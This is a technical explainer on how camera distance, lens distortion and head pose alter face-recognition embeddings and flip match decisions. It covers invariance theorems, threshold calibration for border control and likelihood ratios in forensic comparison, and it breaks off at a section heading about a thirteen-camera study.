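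A difference in camera distance makes any two photographs look less alike, so accuracy on pairs of different people rose from 84% to 92%. The false match rate (FMR) fell from 16% to 8% while the false non-match rate (FNMR) rose from 3% to 31%, much as they would if a face matcher's threshold were raised. Another 22 students, who had spent two years on the same course as the people in the pictures, were right more than 96% of the time in every condition.

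Human vision seems to use apparent distance to correct the shape of a face, which may be why you don't see a friend's nose swell as they walk towards you. In a further experiment, Noyes and Jenkins showed 30 new viewers pairs of one close and one distant photograph, with lines and shading that suggested depth. Viewers recognised 78% of the pairs that showed the same person when the close photograph was large and the distant one small, as in real life, but 70% when the sizes were swapped. A face matcher's alignment step scales every face to the same size, which removes this clue to distance before the network processes the image.

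The experiment used only 18 faces and compared two distances that are far apart, so we can't use the drop from 97% to 69% to predict what happens between, say, 1 m and 2 m.

### Lens distortion is something else

The enlarged nose of a close-up comes from perspective, whereas radial distortion comes from the lens, which can bend straight lines, most visibly in fish-eye pictures. The bending depends on how far a point lies from the centre of the picture. Kabbani, Le Pessot and colleagues (2025), in *Radial Distortion in Face Images*, a study from the Norwegian university NTNU, use a simple formula for it:

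$$x_u = \frac{x_d}{1+\lambda r^2}, \qquad y_u = \frac{y_d}{1+\lambda r^2}$$

Here $(x_d, y_d)$ is the distorted position of a point, $(x_u, y_u)$ its position without distortion, $r$ the distance of the distorted point from the centre, and $\lambda$ the strength of the distortion. Depth doesn't appear in the formula, so once you know $\lambda$ for a lens, you can straighten any picture it takes without knowing the shape of the head, which is impossible with perspective distortion.

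Correcting the stretching at the edges of wide pictures doesn't correct perspective distortion either. Alhawwary and colleagues tested several corrections on the Caltech portraits, trying to make photographs taken from 60 cm match photographs taken from 480 cm. Without correction, facial landmarks were off by an average of 4.1 pixels in an image 512 pixels wide. A method designed for edge stretching left the error at 4.1 pixels, while their own depth-based method reduced it to 2.3.

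Kabbani and colleagues tested how radial distortion affects recognition by applying varying amounts of it to a well-known collection of more than 13,000 face photographs and running ArcFace on the results. They also trained a detector for distorted images. When they discarded the images that the detector rated worst, the false non-match rate (FNMR) hardly fell from its starting value of 5%, as would be expected if distortion were not the cause of the errors.

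Kabbani and colleagues warn against concluding that ArcFace is immune. They think cropping explains the result, because in their examples, pictures they distorted before cropping to the face looked much less bent than pictures they cropped before distorting. Another possible reason is that the detector, which had learned only to separate distorted images from normal ones, was poor at ranking mild cases above severe ones. All the test images were distorted, so discarding its worst-rated images would then be close to discarding at random. Cropping does not reduce perspective distortion in the same way, because the nose and the ears keep their relative sizes.

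### What the passport standards ask

The 2019 international standard for face images in identity documents limits the distance between the plane of the eyes and the camera's image plane. *Facial Metrics for EES (EESFM)*, a 2022 report by Merkle, Rathgeb and colleagues for Germany's BSI, gives the limits as 0.7 to 4 m for one-to-one comparison, such as a border gate checking a traveller against a passport, and 1 to 4 m for searching a database. At the 0.7 m minimum, the nose in the earlier example is still magnified nearly 20% more than the ears.

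According to Kabbani and colleagues, the standard also limits "magnification distortion" to 7%. If that means the magnification of the nose tip relative to the eyes, the example face passes at 0.7 m, where the distortion is 5%, but fails in a selfie taken 30 cm from the nose, where it is 12%.

National rules have been looser. When Noyes and Jenkins looked at them in 2017, the United States required a camera distance of at least 4 feet and Australia at least 1.2 m, neither with an upper limit, while the EU and UK guidance specified only the size of the head in the picture. Head size doesn't show how far away the camera was, because a longer focal length can make a distant face as large as a near one.

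Camera distance is difficult to check after a photograph has been taken. The standard's file format, *Information technology — Extensible biometric data interchange formats*, has fields for the camera distance and the focal length, and a phone may store the distance in the photo file, but a scanned print has no such record. If you know the focal length and nobody has cropped or resized the picture, you can estimate the distance from the spacing of the eyes, which Merkle and colleagues put at 60 to 65 mm for most people. They consider a separate estimate hardly worth the effort, because checks on the size and position of the head cover distance indirectly, provided the focal length is reasonable. It may not be in a photograph that an applicant uploads from home.

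## Why a learned face embedding changes with viewpoint

A face matcher would never flip if it computed the same embedding for a person from every viewpoint. The usual explanation of why it doesn't has four steps:

1. A single image doesn't fix the 3D shape of what it shows, so no useful function of one image can ignore viewpoint completely for every possible object.
2. Faces have similar shapes, so a network can learn to ignore viewpoint approximately.
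3. Training rewards this only for the viewpoints in the training photographs, which mostly show faces from near the front.
4. The embedding therefore drifts at viewpoints that are rare in the training data.

Most of this holds up, but the rarity of steep views in the training data is only part of the problem. Steep views are harder to recognise even when the training data contain plenty of them.

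### Invariance and equivariance

A function is invariant under a change if its output stays fixed, and equivariant if its output changes in a predictable way. As before, let $f$ be the whole route from image to embedding and $T$ a change of viewpoint. Then the two properties are

$$f(T(x)) = f(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(T(x)) = M_T\, f(x)$$

where $M_T$ is a rule that depends on the change of viewpoint but not on whose face it is. A landmark detector should be equivariant under shifts: if you slide a photograph ten pixels to the left, the detected eyes should also move ten pixels to the left. A face matcher should be invariant, because the person stays the same when the camera moves.

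Equivariance would be nearly as useful. If you knew how far the camera had moved, you could undo $M_T$ and compare the embeddings as if both came from the front. *Pose-invariant face recognition via feature-space pose frontalization* (2025) takes a similar approach, correcting the embedding of a side view with an estimate of the head's pose.

Exact equivariance fails for solid heads because a front view does not determine the side view. Two people whose noses differ only in how far they stick out can look identical from the front, so their front views get the same embedding. Applying $M_T$ to that embedding gives the same side-view embedding for both people, so an equivariant matcher could not tell their side views apart, even though those views differ.

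Face embeddings are best described as approximately invariant to viewpoint. They drift as the viewpoint changes, and the drift is partly regular, but it varies too much from person to person to count as equivariance.

### No exact invariance for arbitrary objects

In *Limitations of Non Model-Based Recognition Schemes* (1992), Moses and Ullman proved that a function that is invariant to viewpoint for all possible objects must be constant. Such a function gives the same output for every image, so it can't recognise anything. Their proof treats objects as sets of points in space and assumes the camera is so far away that depth doesn't affect size in the image.

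The proof uses the fact that an invariant function must give two objects the same value if they share even one image. Suppose objects $a$ and $b$ have $n$ points each, and we replace the first point of $a$ with the first point of $b$. If a camera looks along the line through that point's old and new positions, both positions appear as the same dot in the image. The old and new versions of $a$ therefore share an image, so they must have the same value. Replacing the remaining points one at a time turns $a$ into $b$ without changing the value, so $a$ and $b$ must have the same value too.

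Two heads that differ only in how far the nose sticks out look the same from the front. If they differ only in the distance between the eyes, they look the same directly from the side.

Burns, Weiss and Riseman (1993) showed in *View variation of point-set and line-segment features* that the same limit holds for true perspective (the projection of a pinhole camera) and for any number of points.

Moses and Ullman showed that a viewpoint-invariant function is still constant if it may give wrong values from up to about 14% of viewing directions for each object, provided that these directions are similar for similar objects. Letting the values for one object vary within a range and applying a threshold, as face matchers do, doesn't avoid this result. If the ranges for different objects don't overlap, rounding each range to a single value gives an exactly invariant function, which must be constant.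 If they do overlap, the images in the overlap count as mistakes. The function must also be constant if it uses the brightness of each point, as long as the lighting can change along with the viewpoint.

The theorem applies to schemes whose function doesn't change when they learn a new object. A face matcher is such a scheme because enrolling somebody adds an embedding to the database without changing $f$.

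*Extracting projective structure from single perspective views of 3D point sets* points out that this result concerns only points in general position, although people have often taken it to mean that no 3D structure has invariants.

Flat objects, such as a printed photograph being photographed again, are an exception to the theorem. Every homography preserves two numbers computed from a pattern of five landmarks, and these numbers can differ between pictures, so they are a useful exact invariant. The theorem therefore cannot explain why a matcher fails on a slanted photograph. The cause must be how the system aligns the image, what the network learned, or detail lost to the slant.

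A finite list of known objects is another exception. Basri and Moses (1999), in *When is it Possible to Identify 3D Objects From Single Images*, showed under a somewhat more permissive camera model that such a list has only finitely many ambiguous views. A system that stored the exact head shape of everyone alive could in principle name a person from almost any perfect image. Real matchers have no such list, and their images are noisy, so heads that look almost the same from some angle can be as hard to tell apart as heads that look exactly the same.

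### What a shared face shape makes possible

The theorem still holds when the objects are all faces. Moses and Ullman reached the same result for objects that lie close to a common prototype, with faces as their example. Each replacement in the chain can be a small change, so every object along the way still resembles a face.

The theorem stops applying only if the objects share a constraint that breaks this chain, such as mirror symmetry. By the earlier formula for a turned head, a point appears at $X\cos\theta + D\sin\theta$ and its mirror partner at $-X\cos\theta + D\sin\theta$. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the depth and leaves $2X\cos\theta$. If the eyes are 64 mm apart and the mouth is 50 mm wide, these widths shrink to 55.4 mm and 43.3 mm at 30 degrees of yaw, but their ratio is still 0.78.

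For a symmetric head, such ratios do not change at all with viewpoint. Moses and Ullman proved that any function that is viewpoint-invariant for all symmetric objects can distinguish only objects that differ in these ratios, so it could not use the length of the nose, for instance.

Basri and Moses got further by no longer requiring the function to work from every viewpoint. They showed that a single image from almost any direction is enough to identify a symmetric object, except that it can't distinguish objects that differ only by a uniform stretch or shear in space. Mirroring the photograph gives a second view from the other side, and two views reveal depth, as two eyes do. The method fails when the camera lies in the plane of symmetry, as in an exactly frontal view, because the mirrored photograph then shows nothing new. It also fails when the view is exactly side-on.

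They proved a stronger result, that objects that are weighted mixtures of a few prototypes can be identified from every viewpoint. 3D face models similarly describe heads as mixtures of scanned heads. Both results assume that every point is visible and that the measurements are free of noise, and neither provides a method for computing the invariants. The results show that the image contains the information, but not that a network extracts it.

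Leibo, Liao and colleagues (2016), in *View-tolerant face recognition and Hebbian learning imply mirror-symmetric neural tuning*, give a mechanism by which a system could learn approximate invariance. They built it to explain cells in the brains of macaque monkeys. The system stores many views of some familiar people and describes a new face $x$ by its resemblance to each of them:

$$\mu_k(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \eta\big(x\cdot w_{k,i}\big)$$

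Here $w_{k,i}$ is the view of person $k$ from angle $i$, $N$ is the number of stored views, and $\eta$ is a simple function such as squaring. If the new face points 40 degrees to the left, the stored views near that angle contribute most to the sum, and if it turns to the front, the frontal views do. A stranger who resembles person $k$ from the front will usually also resemble that person from the side, so the total hardly changes as the face turns.

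This works only for objects whose appearance changes in similar ways as they turn, and only for angles at which the system has stored views. Leibo and colleagues argue that ordinary supervised training can achieve the same approximate invariance if the training set is suitable. In their tests on pairs of faces, accuracy fell as they widened the range of angles from 5 to 95 degrees on either side of the frontal view.

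If exact invariance can't be achieved, the next best option is to keep all images of one object close together. *Generalizing invariants for 3-D to 2-D matching* (1994) describes a true invariant as one that maps all images of an object to a single point in some space. Where none exists, the paper's method is to find the simplest region that contains them. The clusters that ArcFace training produces are regions of this kind, but views missing from the training set may fall outside them.

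### Training photographs are mostly frontal

In *PoseFace*, Meng, Xu and colleagues (2021) estimated the head angles in MS1MV2, the large ArcFace training set described earlier. Only 0.19% of the images, about 11,000, showed a face turned by more than 60 degrees. That is one image for every eight people in the set, so more than 85% of the people must have none. For them, training never pulls such a view towards the same centre as a frontal one. Meng and colleagues point out that profile faces are harder to photograph, and harder for software to detect and align.

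Measuring the effect of such a gap requires training sets that differ in nothing else. In *Empirically Analyzing the Effect of Dataset Biases on Deep Face Recognition Systems*, Kortylewski, Egger and colleagues (2017) made such sets from 30 artificial people, whom they could render at any angle. They trained two older network designs, AlexNet and VGG-16, to identify these people.

When the training images covered yaw only up to 45 degrees to either side, AlexNet and VGG-16 did well within that range and much worse outside it. Averaged over all test angles, AlexNet identified 77.6% of the faces correctly and VGG-16 85.9%. When the training images covered every yaw angle equally, AlexNet reached 99.98%. With the same number of images concentrated near the front, it still reached 99.23%, but most of its errors were at extreme angles. A network can therefore have an excellent overall score and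 still be weak at the angles that few photographs cover.

Networks were better at recognising faces at angles between those in their training set. After training on faces at exactly 45 degrees left, straight ahead and 45 degrees right, VGG-16 recognised every face at the angles in between, but AlexNet did not. Both networks performed poorly when the training set showed different people at different ranges of angles. Real collections are similarly uneven, since only a few people in them have profile photographs.

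These networks only had to identify 30 people seen in training, which is easier than comparing strangers. Kortylewski, Schneider and colleagues later trained a network with a real matcher design, first on artificial faces spread evenly over yaw angles up to 90 degrees either side, and then on real photographs (*Training Deep Face Recognition Systems with Synthetic Data*, 2018). On three test collections of real photographs, it did better than a network trained on the real photographs alone. But the artificial faces also added new people and new lighting, so the gain can't be attributed to viewpoint alone.

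### Viewpoint information inside the embedding

Face embeddings are not invariant to viewpoint, because the camera angle can be worked out from them. *Face and Image Representation in Deep CNN Features*, a 2017 paper from the University of Texas at Dallas by Parde, Castillo and colleagues, showed this using embeddings of 24,502 images from two face recognition networks. The researchers fitted a linear formula to 18,000 of them and predicted the head angles for the rest, repeating this 20 times with different random splits. They predicted yaw to within 8.06 degrees for one network and 8.59 degrees for the other, although both networks had been trained only to recognise people.

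For pitch, the task was only to predict whether it was within 8 degrees of level, and the predictions were right 77.0% and 71.5% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the images had roughly level pitch, so always answering "level" would also have been right more than half the time. The random splits could also put photographs of one person, or even frames of one video, in both the training and test sets, which makes prediction easier.

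A later study from the same group, *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature* (Hill, Parde and colleagues, 2018), avoided some of these problems by rendering laser scans of 140 heads at known angles. It used five yaw angles from 0 to 60 degrees and two kinds of lighting. A network trained on 5.7 million photographs separated the 140 people almost perfectly across these conditions. Yet a linear formula could still estimate the viewpoint from the network's embeddings with an average error of 6.34 degrees, and identify the lighting correctly 95% of the time.

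Hill and colleagues then drew a flat map of the embeddings. Each person's images formed a cluster, which split into two groups by lighting. Within each group, the views lined up in order of angle, "like beads on a chain". So a network can encode viewpoint and still recognise people well, as long as each person's embeddings stay separate from everyone else's.

They also used caricature to vary how distinctive each face was. Exaggerating a face's differences from the average moved its images further from other people's and reduced the influence of viewpoint. Blending a face most of the way towards the average had the opposite effect, and images of different people then grouped by viewpoint and lighting. This suggests that a change of viewpoint harms recognition more for people with unremarkable faces, although the blended faces were closer to average than most real ones.

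Parde and colleagues found that viewpoint also changes some real people's embeddings much more than others'. For 38 people with at least 20 frontal and 20 profile images each, they tested which of a network's 320 embedding numbers differed reliably between the two views. Only 2.5% of the numbers did for George W. Bush, compared with more than half for one other person. The seven people whose numbers changed least were also easier for the network to recognise. If viewpoint changed every embedding by the same rule, people would be expected to vary less than this, so the result is evidence against strict equivariance. But part of the variation may come from the number and quality of each person's photographs.

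Viewpoint also affects an embedding's length (its magnitude as a vector) before the system scales it to 1. Parde and colleagues found that the shortest embeddings included those of faces seen from extreme angles, as well as blurred and partly covered faces. Scaling removes this sign of a poor image. It may also increase the error, since a disturbance of a given size changes the direction of a short embedding more than that of a long one.

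Networks can retain head pose without training on faces. *On the rankability of visual embeddings* (2025) tested seven general-purpose image networks on videos of people turning their heads. A read-out from their embeddings ranked the images by pitch, and on held-out videos this ranking had an average correlation of 0.80 with the true order. Face training therefore has to suppress viewpoint information that image networks tend to encode anyway.

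### Moving a feature or replacing it

When the viewpoint changes, the distances between the eyes, nose and mouth change in the picture. Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, tested how strongly embeddings respond to such distances by editing frontal photographs of 48 women. In some versions they changed the layout by moving the eyes closer together or further apart, or by moving the mouth up or down. In others they kept the layout but replaced the eyes or the mouth with another woman's.

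The researchers then compared opposite versions of each face, such as one with the mouth moved up and one with it moved down, or two with mouths from different donors. In both networks they tested, changing the layout altered the embedding more than replacing features did, and moving the mouth had the largest effect.

The layout changes also altered more of the raw pixel values than the feature replacements did, which could have explained the result. Strehle and colleagues measured the difference between each pair of pictures before and after the network processed them. The difference grew for layout changes and stayed about the same for replaced features. The networks seem to amplify layout changes, which makes sense for a system that has to separate similar faces. But the experiment used frontal photographs of women and hand-made edits, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in general.

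A tilt changes some of the same distances. If you tilt a flat photograph back by 30 degrees, the vertical distance between the nose and mouth shrinks to 87% of its original length while the distance between the eyes stays the same, much as if the mouth were higher on the face. Turning the photograph sideways brings the eyes closer together relative to the height of the face. On a solid head, the nose tip also shifts. Alignment doesn't remove any of these changes.

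Sensitivity to layout therefore plausibly makes embeddings sensitive to tilt, but this is an inference, because Strehle and colleagues didn't tilt any faces. A tilt changes many distances at once in a consistent pattern, and a network trained on many slightly tilted faces may have learned to discount that pattern while still responding when only the mouth is moved. It can't discount the pattern entirely, though, because some people do have a shorter distance between nose and mouth, and a network that ignored this difference would confuse them with others.

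### The best place for a camera

In the 2023 paper *PoseBias*, Choithwani, Almeida and Egger tested whether face recognition is equally accurate from every angle when each angle has the same amount of training data, as it would be if rare viewpoints were the whole problem. They used 1,000 artificial people and 117 camera positions, up to 60 degrees to either side and 40 degrees up or down. For each position, they trained a separate network on 100,000 images from around that position, then tested it on new images of the same people from there.

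Even so, accuracy depended heavily on the angle. When the camera was level with the face, accuracy was 85.5% from straight ahead and 94.5% from 20 degrees to one side, but only about 40% from 60 degrees to either side. The networks for steep views had as many training images as the others, so a lack of steep images in this training can't explain the drop.

The best positions were near the front but not exactly frontal. Choithwani and colleagues suggest that a slightly turned face reveals more about depth. This fits Basri and Moses's proof that symmetry gives no help in the special case of an exactly frontal view. However, the measurements are too noisy to identify the best angle. When Choithwani and colleagues repeated the frontal test five times with different artificial people, accuracy averaged 89.0% with a standard deviation of 3.7 points, so the advantage of the 20-degree position could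 be due to chance.

The best camera position also depended on the task and the training data. A network that located landmarks instead of recognising people had the lowest error with the camera about 40 degrees to one side, and steep pitch did less harm. When Choithwani and colleagues trained a single recognition network on all angles equally, the best position moved to slightly below the face. This network did substantially worse at the favourable angles than the networks that specialised in those angles.

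The single network's accuracy still varied strongly with angle, and Choithwani and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of a view matters more than bias in the training data. Their evidence for this has two weaknesses. The recognition networks were trained on real photographs, in which frontal views are common, before they were trained on artificial faces. The single network's new training set also covered yaw angles only up to 60 degrees, while the test images for the outermost positions were spread around 60 degrees, so about half of them were outside that range.

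Kortylewski and colleagues got a nearly perfect result from evenly spread angles, which seems to contradict these findings. But their network had to tell apart only 30 people, with no changes in pitch or expression, and half a face may be enough to distinguish so few. Among 1,000 people, some will differ mainly in parts that a steep view hides or squeezes together, and more photographs from the same angle can't recover that detail.

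## How a changed embedding becomes a reversed decision

A change of viewpoint moves an embedding by some angle, but the system outputs only "same person" or "different people". Whether that output changes depends on how far apart the two embeddings being compared were initially, which direction one of them moves, and the threshold.

### Scores as angles

If the threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.36, for example, two embeddings match when the angle between them is at most 68.9 degrees. Two identical files start with the same embedding, so re-rendering one of them reverses the decision only if its embedding moves by more than 68.9 degrees, in any direction.

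Two ordinary photographs of one person might score 0.45, which corresponds to an angle of 63.3 degrees between their embeddings. If re-rendering one photograph moves its embedding directly away from the other, a shift of just over 5.6 degrees is enough to change the decision from match to non-match.

That is the worst case, because angles on a sphere add up fully only if both steps go the same way. *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (2021) gives the exact limits. If a pair scores $s$ and one embedding then moves by the angle $\delta$, the new score lies between

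$$s\cos\delta - \sqrt{1-s^2}\,\sin\delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad s\cos\delta + \sqrt{1-s^2}\,\sin\delta$$

The midpoint, $s\cos\delta$, is the score after a sideways shift, neither towards the other embedding nor away from it. In 512 dimensions, almost every random direction is close to sideways. If the shift were random, the pair that scores 0.45 would therefore fall to the threshold of 0.36 only after a shift of about 36.9 degrees, since cos 36.9° ≈ 0.8 and 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36. Changes of viewpoint aren't random, though, and some raise the score. If the photograph on file shows the face from the left, moving the second camera to the left will usually raise it.

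The embeddings of two identical files start zero degrees apart, so one must shift by at least 68.9 degrees to reverse the match. Every other matching pair starts closer to the threshold, so a smaller shift can be enough. Starting with identical files also isolates the effect of viewpoint, because none of the angle comes from differences in lighting, expression or age.

Passing this test therefore provides little reassurance. After a 40-degree sideways shift, two copies of the same file still match comfortably with a score of 0.77, while the ordinary pair drops to 0.34 and fails to match.

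Even when both photographs are frontal, the embeddings of the same person are already separated by a good part of the angle that the threshold allows. *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition* (Apila, 2026), a study of border control, reports scores from a small network called EdgeFace. Pairs of controlled frontal portraits showing the same person had a mean score of 0.876, or about 29 degrees. For frontal photographs taken in everyday conditions, the mean was 0.692, or about 46 degrees.

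### Two matches don't make a third

A face recognition system can match photograph A to B and B to C but fail to match A to C, even when all three show the same person. Suppose A shows the face from the left, B from the front and C from the right, and that the embeddings of A and B are 40 degrees apart, as are those of B and C. Both pairs score 0.77 and match. If the embedding moves in the same direction from B to C as it did from A to B, A and C are 80 degrees apart and score 0.17, so they don't match.

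The steps could also partly cancel, which would leave A and C closer together. Two images are guaranteed to match each other only when both are within half the permitted angle of a common reference. For example, at a threshold of 0.36, any two photographs that each score at least 0.83 against a third must match each other.

Whether a side view matches can therefore depend on which photograph is on file. Software that sorts a photo collection by linking every matching pair would put A and C in the same group, because both match B. This correctly groups side views that a direct comparison would miss, but a single false match can also merge two people's groups.

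### Gradual drift and sudden failure

A decision can flip abruptly even if the embedding moves smoothly. A drop in score from 0.37 to 0.35 takes a shift of little more than one degree. Early drift has less effect on the score, because the cosine changes slowly near zero degrees. For two copies of one file, the first 20 degrees of shift lower the score from 1 to 0.94, the next 20 lower it to 0.77, and the 20 after that to 0.50.

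In other cases the failure occurs before the network receives the crop. A detector has its own threshold, so it may find a face at one angle and miss it a degree later. A landmark program may place the far eye correctly until the bridge of the nose covers it, and after that can only estimate its position. An error in one landmark changes the whole crop during alignment, so the network receives a different image even though the camera has hardly moved. For example, if one eye landmark jumps down by 10 pixels in a face that otherwise fits the standard 112-pixel template, the best fit moves the face by about 2 pixels, rotates it by about 4 degrees and enlarges it by about 5%.

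Both kinds of failure can occur in the same set of images. *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ* (Schulz, Funk and colleagues, 2025) compared frontal photographs with views from 45 degrees below. The average score was 0.89, well above the threshold of 0.755, but the commercial matcher computed no embedding for about 12% of the images. Lowering the threshold can recover a match whose score has fallen below it, but not one where an image has no embedding.

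Published error rates may not separate missed detections from non-matches in completed comparisons. The ISO/IEC definition of FNMR counts only completed comparisons, but *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1*, a NIST report (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018), gave every failed image a low similarity score, so a missed detection became a non-match. Under the NIST rule, the earlier example of 1,000 steep-angle pairs would have an FNMR of 14.5% instead of 5%. The choice of rule matters most for difficult photographs. One product in the NIST test failed to process 0.13% of visa photographs but 15.9% of unconstrained press photographs, which differ in lighting and sharpness as well as viewpoint.

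### Strangers who match because both are in profile

A new viewpoint can also push the score of two different people over the threshold. Cao, Rong and colleagues (2018) examined both kinds of error in *Pose-Robust Face Recognition via Deep Residual Equivariant Mapping*, which introduced DREAM, a correction for profile embeddings. They sorted pairs of celebrity photographs by the yaw of both faces and used a single threshold, set where the two overall error rates were equal. The false non-matches came mostly from pairs with one frontal face and one profile, while the false matches were concentrated among pairs in which both faces were turned far to the side.

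In a two-dimensional map of the network's embeddings, frontal photographs formed a separate cluster for each person, while profiles of different people overlapped. This suggests why recognition can fail on profiles. Cao and colleagues attribute the overlap largely to the shortage of profiles in the training data.

A rough calculation with the earlier numbers shows how one shift can cause both errors. Assume that frontal embeddings of strangers are at right angles and score 0, and that turning to profile moves everyone's embedding 36.9 degrees towards one shared direction, which is at right angles to all the frontal embeddings. Each profile embedding is then 0.8 times the frontal embedding plus 0.6 times the shared direction.

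| Pair | Both frontal | One frontal, one profile | Both profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two strangers | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Two ordinary photos of one person | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.65 |

The strangers now match when both faces are in profile, and the ordinary pair barely matches when only one face is. A slightly larger shift produces both errors. Parde and colleagues found that real embeddings don't all move by the same rule, so the table explains the pattern of errors but can't predict how common they are.

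In the Amazon paper *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition* (2021), Deng, Xiong and colleagues found a similar pattern for damaged images. They blurred, covered, shrank or distorted photographs until nobody could recognise the faces. The embeddings of these photographs gathered in a single cluster, whatever the type of damage. Two bad photographs of different people can therefore match, and a bad photograph of someone can fail to match a good one of the same person. Faces nearer the cluster tended to be turned further from the camera, but the clustering only partly explains the side-view errors, because a face in sharp profile is still recognisable.

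The paper proposes a third verdict, "unsure", for any pair in which one embedding lies too close to the centre of that cluster. In a test that counted all unsure pairs as non-matches, this reduced the error rate by 58% at an FMR of one in 100,000. A few bad images probably cause most of the high scores between strangers, so excluding them allows a lower threshold for everyone else. The lower threshold would then prevent more misses than the unsure verdicts cause.

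Other evidence on viewpoint and false matches is indirect. *Can Facial Uniqueness be Inferred from Impostor Scores?* (2013) compared an average face with photographs of 250 people from different cameras, using four matchers of the time. The researchers marked the eyes by hand so that detection errors couldn't affect the scores. According to the thesis *Predicting Performance of a Face Recognition System Based on Image Quality* (2015), scores between different people depended on pose, noise and blur as well as on identity.

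Colbois, de Freitas Pereira and Marcel (2021), in *On the use of automatically generated synthetic image datasets*, found too many false matches among artificial people after software had changed their pose or expression, but they attribute this to the artificial faces being too alike to begin with. Few comparable yaw-by-yaw maps exist for current matchers, so it is unclear how often they confuse two people in profile. The best direct evidence comes from a 2018 network that is weak by today's standards.

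### A threshold fits the photographs that set it

Engineers set a threshold by scoring many non-mated pairs and choosing the score that only the permitted share of them reaches. For an FMR of one in 1,000, this is the score that only the top 0.1% of pairs reach. The threshold depends on both the images and the network, so *On the Capacity of Distinguishable Synthetic Identity Generation under Face Verification* (2026) sets a separate one for each network.

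The crop alone can greatly change the threshold a network needs. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* compared aligned crops with whole images, in which different people also share background and framing. For one network, the threshold for a false match rate of 1% was 0.288 on the crops and 0.402 on the whole images. Thresholds taken from earlier work produced false match rates between 2.3% and 5.4% on whole images, instead of the intended 1%.

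Apila studied the same problem for the Entry/Exit System, the EU's register of non-EU travellers. The rules require the central matcher to miss fewer than 1% of pairs of images of the same person at a false match rate of 0.05%, but they don't specify how each country should set the threshold for its own border checks. Privacy law makes real photographs hard to obtain, so Apila tried artificial faces.

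For an FMR of 0.1%, one artificial collection gave a threshold of 0.492 and another, Syn-Multi-PIE, gave 0.640. The second is the collection that Colbois and colleagues had found too full of look-alikes, which helps explain the high value. Apila then applied the Syn-Multi-PIE thresholds to real photographs:

| Intended FMR | Threshold | FNMR, controlled portraits | FNMR, everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
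| 0.1% | 0.640 | 0.33% | 28.5% |
| 0.05% | 0.663 | 0.66% | 34.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.708 | 1.97% | 48.8% |

The thresholds were far too strict. At the setting meant to let through one stranger in 1,000, the FMR on the real photographs was about one in 500,000 or less. At the strictest setting in the table, the threshold was above the average score of mated everyday photographs, so nearly half of them failed. A threshold can also be too lenient. When Apila applied the lower threshold, 0.492, to the Syn-Multi-PIE faces, 2.39% of strangers matched, 24 times the intended share.

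All the real photographs in this study were frontal, and the everyday ones differed mainly in expression and lighting. The misses therefore show how badly a threshold can transfer, but they don't measure the effect of a turned head.

The error maps from 2018 suggest that a threshold set on frontal pairs is too strict when the system compares a passport photograph with a side view, and too lenient when it compares two side views, so no single threshold can correct both errors. A system could estimate both yaw angles and use a different threshold for each combination. This would bring the FMR back to its target, but the system would still confuse people whose side views get similar embeddings.

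Lowering the threshold for everybody also weakens security. Apila tested 2,175 morphs, which are passport-style pictures blended from two people's faces so that both might travel on one document. The share that matched even the person they resembled less rose from 14% at a threshold of 0.640 to 73% at 0.492.

### Reporting a likelihood ratio

A court doesn't need the software to decide. It can ask how strongly the score supports one explanation over the other, which is what a likelihood ratio measures:

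$$LR = \frac{p(\text{score} \mid \text{same person})}{p(\text{score} \mid \text{different people})}$$

*Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, 2026), a study from the Netherlands Forensic Institute, explains what a likelihood ratio should mean. If the ratio is 1,000, the observed score is 1,000 times more probable if the images show one person than if they show two. This doesn't make it 1,000 times more likely that the suspect is the person in the picture. If the other evidence puts the odds of that at one to 10,000, the ratio raises them to one to ten.

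Geradts converted scores to likelihood ratios by fitting a logistic regression curve to pairs of faces already known to match or not, and limited how extreme a ratio could become. The ratio changes smoothly with the score, so scores of 0.35 and 0.37 get nearly the same ratio, whereas a threshold of 0.36 would give them opposite verdicts. A small drift in the embedding therefore changes the evidence only slightly, and a ratio near 1 means that the comparison is nearly worthless as evidence.

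Like a threshold, the curve can still be wrong for a particular case. Geradts tested eight matchers on 4,991 artificial people from 18 ancestry groups. Using a single curve for everyone overstated the evidence for groups whose members the matcher tends to score as similar to one another, and understated it for Europeans. Averaged over seven of the matchers, the groups at the extremes differed by more than a factor of five. Tests on real photographs showed a bias in the same direction, although its size varied.

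Geradts didn't vary viewpoint separately, but the same reasoning applies. If strangers in profile score higher against each other than strangers seen from the front, a curve fitted to frontal pairs will overstate the evidence that two profiles show the same person. The curve will probably understate that evidence when comparing a frontal face with a profile, because even images of the same person can then be expected to get only a middling score.

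The regression could include the yaw angles. Geradts did something similar with image quality, and for one matcher the penalty for misleading ratios on video fell from 0.44 to 0.26, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always reporting a ratio of 1. The gap between ancestry groups stayed the same, so correcting for one factor can leave the effect of another unchanged.

Geradts also rescaled each photograph's scores by the mean and spread of its scores against 600 artificial passport photographs, which lowers the scores of a face that resembles everybody. After this rescaling, a curve fitted to artificial faces worked almost as well on surveillance pictures of 130 real people as one fitted to the real pictures. To correct for similarity caused by a shared viewpoint, the artificial photographs would have to include side views, because a profile can resemble other profiles without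 resembling any passport photograph.

A border gate, unlike a court, has to open or stay shut, so someone must choose a minimum likelihood ratio. If the same curve converts scores to ratios for every image, and the ratio rises with the score, this is the same as choosing a minimum score. A small change in score can then reverse the decision again. The software also can't produce a ratio for an image in which it finds no face. The commercial matcher in Geradts's study failed on 22% of the images at its default setting for the smallest acceptable distance between the eyes, and on 3.3% after Geradts lowered it.

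## What controlled tests have measured

Two ordinary photographs of one person usually differ in lighting, expression, age and camera as well as viewpoint, so a failed match could have several causes. To isolate viewpoint on a real face, researchers need several cameras around one person, recording in the same session under the same lamps. A German study did this with 13 cameras.

### One face, thirteen cameras

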